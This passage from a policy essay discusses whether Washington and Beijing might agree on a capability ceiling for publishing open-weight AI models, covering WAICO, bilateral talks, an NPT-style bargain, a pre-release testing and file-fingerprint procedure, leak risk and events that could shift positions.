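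Reference models can lose their status under the code. A company that relied on one then has six months to find another or complete the assessments it skipped. This works for a hosted model, because its provider can add safeguards or withdraw it, but six months is far too late for a published model. The agency should therefore check that the reference is still valid just before the upload.

Closed developers could report the abilities of their internal models to the agency in confidence. The agency would publish only a level for each field, without naming the company or the model. Open developers would then know that the test used the real frontier, if they trusted both the reports and the agency.

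A ceiling would not solve the problem of a developer in a non-member country who publishes a model that scores 85. Companies in member countries would have to keep models that score 70 private while their customers downloaded the better one. The agency could hold a special review of whether releasing another model at that level would add any danger, and sometimes it would not. But if the agency granted an exception every time, the ceiling would rise with outsiders' releases.

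## What would lead Washington and Beijing to accept or refuse such a rule

A common ceiling would have little effect without China, whose companies publish most of the strongest open models. Beijing is unlikely to accept one that leaves out the United States, whose companies run the strongest closed models. The two governments already have forums where they could discuss such a ceiling, but none was set up to regulate model releases.

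### The forums that exist

The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) has the most members and the closest connection to open models. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. The agreement aims to steer AI in a "beneficial, safe and fair direction", according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026). Caixin Global (2026) reported that the founders include Russia, Brazil, Indonesia, Pakistan and Ethiopia, and that the organisation operates outside the United Nations system. No major Western democracy signed. By November, WAICO had 38 founding members, according to Xinhua, and China had become the first to ratify the agreement.

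WAICO's main functions include harmonising technical standards and supporting an open-source ecosystem, according to RCC's *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization Established* (2026), a summary from a communications body of post-Soviet states. Xinhua reported in July that WAICO would also widen access to AI technology and services, and that membership would not place "unnecessary" constraints on any country's AI development. Neither account mentions a commitment to give members a particular model or a rule on publishing weights.

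Cheung and Wang compare WAICO with the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up about a decade ago. The bank offers loans, while WAICO mainly offers access to models, many of which Chinese companies have already released openly. A country that refuses to join can still download Qwen, so WAICO has little to bargain with. A release rule that applied only to WAICO members would also mostly bind Chinese developers, whom Beijing can restrict without a treaty.

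The United States and China also agreed in May to hold new bilateral talks on AI safety (Chow, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*, 2026). In September they agreed to discuss AI's risks and benefits and to open a channel for AI-related incidents, and the next round of talks is due in November (Slashdot, *China and the US Say They've Agreed to Start Talks About AI*, 2026, quoting Reuters). Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that either side should be able to warn the other promptly of serious incidents involving its own models. Public statements did not explain who would staff the channel or what would follow a warning (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026).

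The reported terms don't mention release. In *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么*, a commentary for the Chinese news outlet Caixin, Gilad Abiri (2026) proposes that the two governments next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system. Such requirements would matter especially for open models, because once a model is published, a warning could only help the other side defend itself.

Britain made the newest proposal on 30 November, when the UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand* that Britain would use its 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact". The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. The announced subjects do not include the release of model weights, although "independent checks" could come to include tests before release.

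The G20 is a better place than WAICO to negotiate a rule on release, since its members include the United States, China and France, where Mistral is based. But it works by consensus, so either Washington or Beijing could block a compact, and its declarations are not legally binding. Prime Minister Andy Burnham also wants countries to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. Governments could sign that and still disagree about open weights, because a user who runs a downloaded model may control that copy even though its developer no longer does.

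### What Beijing stands to lose and gain

Beijing would almost certainly refuse a licence requirement that applied only to open releases. It would fall mainly on Chinese developers, so China would lose influence in countries that have built on its models. Beijing would also find the requirement awkward to defend after years of official speeches in favour of openness. In June, a Chinese official said that China had firmly rejected "closed and exclusive development models", China Daily reported. A Chinese expert quoted by Ma objects to using a "security" narrative to justify technological blockades, and Beijing would probably describe the licence as an example of this.

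A rule that also covered closed models would remove much of this objection, but the problem of trust would remain. Graylin and colleagues describe Chinese participants at the Shanghai conference who were willing to cooperate but doubted that the United States would honour an agreement. People's Daily's *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026) reports that early that November, the US government ordered federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek's products and services from their systems. This was an ordinary government purchasing decision, but it came only weeks after the two presidents agreed to talk.

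The threat of cyberattacks is the first reason Beijing might accept a rule. Webster thinks this threat may matter less than outsiders expect, because Chinese officials already considered their systems very vulnerable to American spying and sabotage. A stronger open model would change their position most if it helped a group that had the skill, computing power and motive to attack China but lacked a good enough model. Webster isn't sure that such a group exists.

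Beijing may worry more about blame. Webster expects recriminations like those over Covid if people think a Chinese model caused a cyber catastrophe. An international agency would give China some protection, since Beijing could point out that foreign experts had tested the model and found it below the ceiling.

Beijing could reduce both risks by restricting Chinese releases on its own, without letting foreign inspectors into its companies. An international rule is more useful to Beijing if it stops foreign companies from publishing too. Otherwise China would give up the influence that comes with open models, and an American or French company could publish an equally dangerous model a few months later.

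Acceptance also depends on how a proposal describes the danger. Graylin found that Chinese regulators mostly thought of safety as control over information, and he expected little interest in proposals about loss of control over AI. He thought joint work against criminals who use AI for cyber, biological or chemical attacks had a better chance. DeepSeek's December policy, which covers loss of control, suggests that at least one leading company now takes that risk more seriously than Graylin's contacts did in July.

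Several of the people Graylin met brought up an international standard for safety evaluation without being asked. They had in mind something like the International Atomic Energy Agency's (IAEA) inspections of nuclear sites. He calls this the most concrete opening for a multilateral agreement that he found. But these were conversations at a conference and did not commit the Chinese government to anything.

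China would probably ask for something in return, and the request Graylin heard most often was for Washington to remove Chinese companies from its sanctions and export-control lists. Several people also argued that American chip controls make Chinese AI less safe because labs short of computing power test less thoroughly. Chips supplied for safety tests could also be used to train new models, so Washington would have good reason not to supply them. An agency could avoid this problem by running the tests on its own machines.

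### What Washington stands to lose and gain

Washington wants American open models to spread and the strongest Chinese ones to be held back. No Chinese government would sign a rule that stated the second aim, but a neutral ceiling on published models might achieve much of it, because for now the ceiling would mostly stop Chinese releases.

The disadvantages for Washington would come later. If its support for American open models succeeded, those models would be subject to the same ceiling. The administration would also have to drop the exemption for open models in its August framework, or at least add a review that met the international standard.

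Washington would find it harder to accept international tests of closed models, which Beijing would probably demand in return. The strongest American models are commercial secrets and have military and intelligence uses. Testers would learn something about how the United States might attack or defend a network. The agency could limit its reports to whether a model exceeded the ceiling, but China would still learn when an American company had made a breakthrough.

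The leading companies might support a rule if it also bound their Chinese competitors. In early December, Dario Amodei said that the American industry should pause development only as part of a global move that included China, according to a Reuters report that Ma cites. Ma quotes a Chinese academic who criticises this as zero-sum thinking. But Beijing has the same reason to avoid holding back alone, and rivals usually use a treaty to make each side's restraint depend on the other's.

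Talks can be worth having even if they produce no rule. Former American officials told Chow that such talks give Washington valuable insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. But Chinese officials can also read Chow's article, and may say less in the meetings as a result.

Even a willing president might struggle to make a lasting promise. A treaty needs the support of two thirds of the Senate. The president can make a lesser agreement alone, but the next president can usually abandon it. Chinese doubts about American promises are therefore reasonable whoever is in office. Washington also has reason to doubt Chinese promises, since Chinese ministries can change their export rules with little outside scrutiny.

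### Peaceful technology in return for restraint

People who design AI agreements often borrow the bargain in the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Countries without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections. In return, Article IV recognises their "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and commits members to "the fullest possible exchange" of equipment, materials and information for that purpose.

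Under the nuclear treaty, the countries that receive help are the ones that promise restraint. This bargain is difficult to apply to AI because Ethiopia and Laos have no frontier models to hold back. A rule on release would mostly restrain Chinese and American companies, and poorer countries would lose the free models those companies might have published. Ethiopia and Laos could still promise not to shelter developers trying to avoid the rule and not to host leaked weights. In exchange, they could reasonably ask for something better than the open models they can already download.

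One possible offer is guaranteed hosted access. Frontier developers would keep their weights but promise to serve every member at a fixed price and exclude none for political reasons. A ministry would get a stronger model than it could download and would not have to buy the hardware to run it. The provider could still block hacking requests and fix faults.

Iran's experience shows why a country might refuse. The United States supplied Iran with a research reactor and its fuel in the 1960s, then stopped supplying the fuel after the 1979 revolution. Iran had joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty by then. It later cited unreliable suppliers as a reason to enrich its own uranium, and the enrichment led to one of the world's longest disputes over proliferation. Iran was also among the countries that signed the WAICO agreement in late July, according to *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Has a Group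 Meeting with Foreign Representatives* (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, 2026).

A supplier can cut off a hosted model immediately, whereas a reactor can keep running on the fuel it already has. Anthropic's customers abroad lost access this way in June. A signed guarantee from the company might not have helped them, because the government ordered the cutoff, so a guarantee would have to bind governments as well.

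Countries that import nuclear fuel have a partial remedy for unreliable suppliers. Since 2019, the IAEA has kept a reserve of low-enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, which an eligible country can buy if its supply breaks down and it can't find a replacement on the market. For AI, a similar agency could hold copies of several frontier models in data centres in neutral countries and take over the service if a supplier withdrew. The developers would have to trust the agency with their most valuable property, and the host country could still seize the machines or cut the power.

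Alternatively, members could share safe models, meaning open-weight models below the ceiling whose developers had filtered dangerous knowledge out of the training data. Nobody could switch these models off. They would suit schools, farms and most hospitals, but would be less useful for cyber defence, because finding a flaw to repair it takes the same skills as finding one to attack. A bargain would probably need both downloadable models for everyday work and hosted access for the dangerous specialities.

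Other countries would still resent the rule even if the supply were reliable. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons in return for a promise to pursue disarmament, which many other members think they have broken. A release rule would similarly leave the strongest models with a few companies in two countries. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined the nuclear treaty, and a government that thinks the release rule is equally unfair could also stay out.

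### How an agency could enforce the rule

IAEA inspectors try to detect a diversion of nuclear material early enough for other countries to act before anyone has a bomb. An agency for AI could easily detect a model's publication, since the developer wants people to notice, but by then thousands of people might have the file.

A workable procedure would therefore start before the upload:

1. The developer tells the agency that it intends to publish a model and gives testers access to the weights.
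2. The testers remove the safeguards, try to make the model more dangerous through fine-tuning, and measure the result against the ceiling.
3. If the model passes, the agency records a digital fingerprint of each file, which is a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
4. After publication, anyone can compute the fingerprint of the public file and check that it matches.

The fingerprint stops a developer from submitting a weak model and publishing a stronger one. It can't cover versions that other people make later, so the second step has to account for them in advance.

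The testers would also have to connect the model to a good "harness", the software that lets it run code and act on its own. Hanna Foerster, the Cambridge researcher, told Hall that much of the danger lies in the harness. A model might pass with a basic harness and become much more dangerous when someone publishes a better one. The agency could leave a margin for this, but it would have to guess how large to make it.

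Open developers would give up less under the procedure than closed ones would. A company about to publish its weights loses only a few weeks' lead by showing them to testers, whereas Anthropic or OpenAI would be exposing a secret it meant to keep. That gives negotiators a reason to start with open models, but doing so would bring back the one-sided rule Beijing has most reason to refuse.

The agency might not need its own laboratories. Graylin describes a proposal from the Shanghai conference for countries to keep their own laws but share tests and recognise one another's results. Its precedent is the 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, in which the American and Soviet navies, while remaining enemies, accepted common rules and signals to avoid dangerous encounters. Each navy could see whether the other was following the rules, but a government testing its own country's models could quietly pass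 one that should have failed.

Open weights make that kind of cheating risky. Once a model is public, a rival government can run the same tests on the same file, as American testers did when they ran GLM-5.2 on their own servers. Washington and Beijing would each know that the other could expose a false result within weeks. Exposure wouldn't undo the release, but the risk of it might discourage a government from approving the release in the first place. Closed models don't offer this check, because outsiders can't rerun the tests without the provider's help.

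Members could punish a developer that published a model without approval. Large hosting sites could remove the model, cloud companies could refuse to run it, and chip suppliers could stop selling to the developer. These penalties would hurt a business with customers and investors, but they would do little about criminals who already had a copy.

#### Leaks

Penalties also don't deter someone who publishes weights anonymously. In early 2023, Meta gave approved researchers access to its first LLaMA model, and within about a week someone had posted the weights online for anyone to download. The more organisations hold a model, the more likely this becomes. If each of *n* holders independently has a chance *q* of leaking it in a given year, then:

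chance of at least one leak = 1 − (1 − *q*)<sup>*n*</sup>

If each holder of a restricted model had a 1% chance of leaking it each year (an invented figure), the risk with only the developer holding it would be 1%. If WAICO's 38 founding members also held copies, the chance of a leak each year would rise to about 32%. Giving every member a copy would protect them all from a cut-off, but it would probably make the model public within a few years. Hosting it in a few shared data centres would be a reasonable compromise.

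A rule also has to deal with a company that deliberately leaks its model's weights to avoid review. Investigators might never prove intent, so the agency could hold developers responsible for poor security whether or not they intended the leak.

#### Publishers outside the agreement

A ceiling works only while it covers the leading developers, as Ion Stoica's doubt about restricting American developers suggests. A US-China agreement alone would cover most of the developers now near the frontier, so it would probably gain some time, but it would become less useful as other countries caught up.

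Members could make it harder for outsiders to catch up by selling advanced chips only to countries that accepted the rule. Nuclear exporters impose similar conditions on sensitive equipment. But American companies design most of the best chips, so Washington would control these sales. China has objected to American chip controls for years and might prefer a weaker agreement to one that gave those controls international approval.

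### Events that would change either government's position

Some events would make both governments more cautious about open release, while others would help one at the expense of the other.

| Event | Likely effect in Beijing | Likely effect in Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers cause a disaster with a Chinese open model | More willing to accept a rule, mainly to limit the blame | More willing to act, but perhaps by banning Chinese models |
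| Attackers cause a disaster with an American open model | More willing, if the rule also binds American companies | Harder to defend the exemption for open models |
| Researchers show that an open model helps beginners make a pathogen | More willing, though filtered training data might seem enough | More willing |
| American open models overtake Chinese ones | Less to lose from limits on openness | More to lose |
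| The United States puts more Chinese AI companies on its sanctions lists | Less willing to trust any agreement | Little direct effect |

Webster expects Beijing to curb open releases only when risks that it can't reduce in other ways outweigh the economic and reputational benefits. A demonstration of biological risk might therefore lead to rules on training data and on what models must refuse, instead of a ban on publishing weights. He doesn't expect fear of dissidents to prompt such curbs, because surveillance and identity checks already make it hard to organise online in China, with or without AI.

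A disaster could also make an agreement harder to reach. If attackers used a Chinese model against American hospitals, Congress might want to punish China before negotiating with it, and Beijing might deny that the model was Chinese. The incident channel could help if both sides had already agreed how to identify a model from the traces of an attack.

The lead in open models may pass from one country to the other, and each government's view of a fair rule could change with it. They would probably find it easiest to agree on a capability limit that no model had yet reached, since neither would have to withdraw a product and neither would know whose company the rule would stop first. It may already be too late to set such a limit for cyberattacks, because Washington restricted Mythos 5 in June and MiniMax has held back some of M4's abilities. Biology looks like a better place to start, because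 neither country's companies earn much from helping beginners with dangerous pathogens, and an outbreak could reach both countries regardless of who had published the model.
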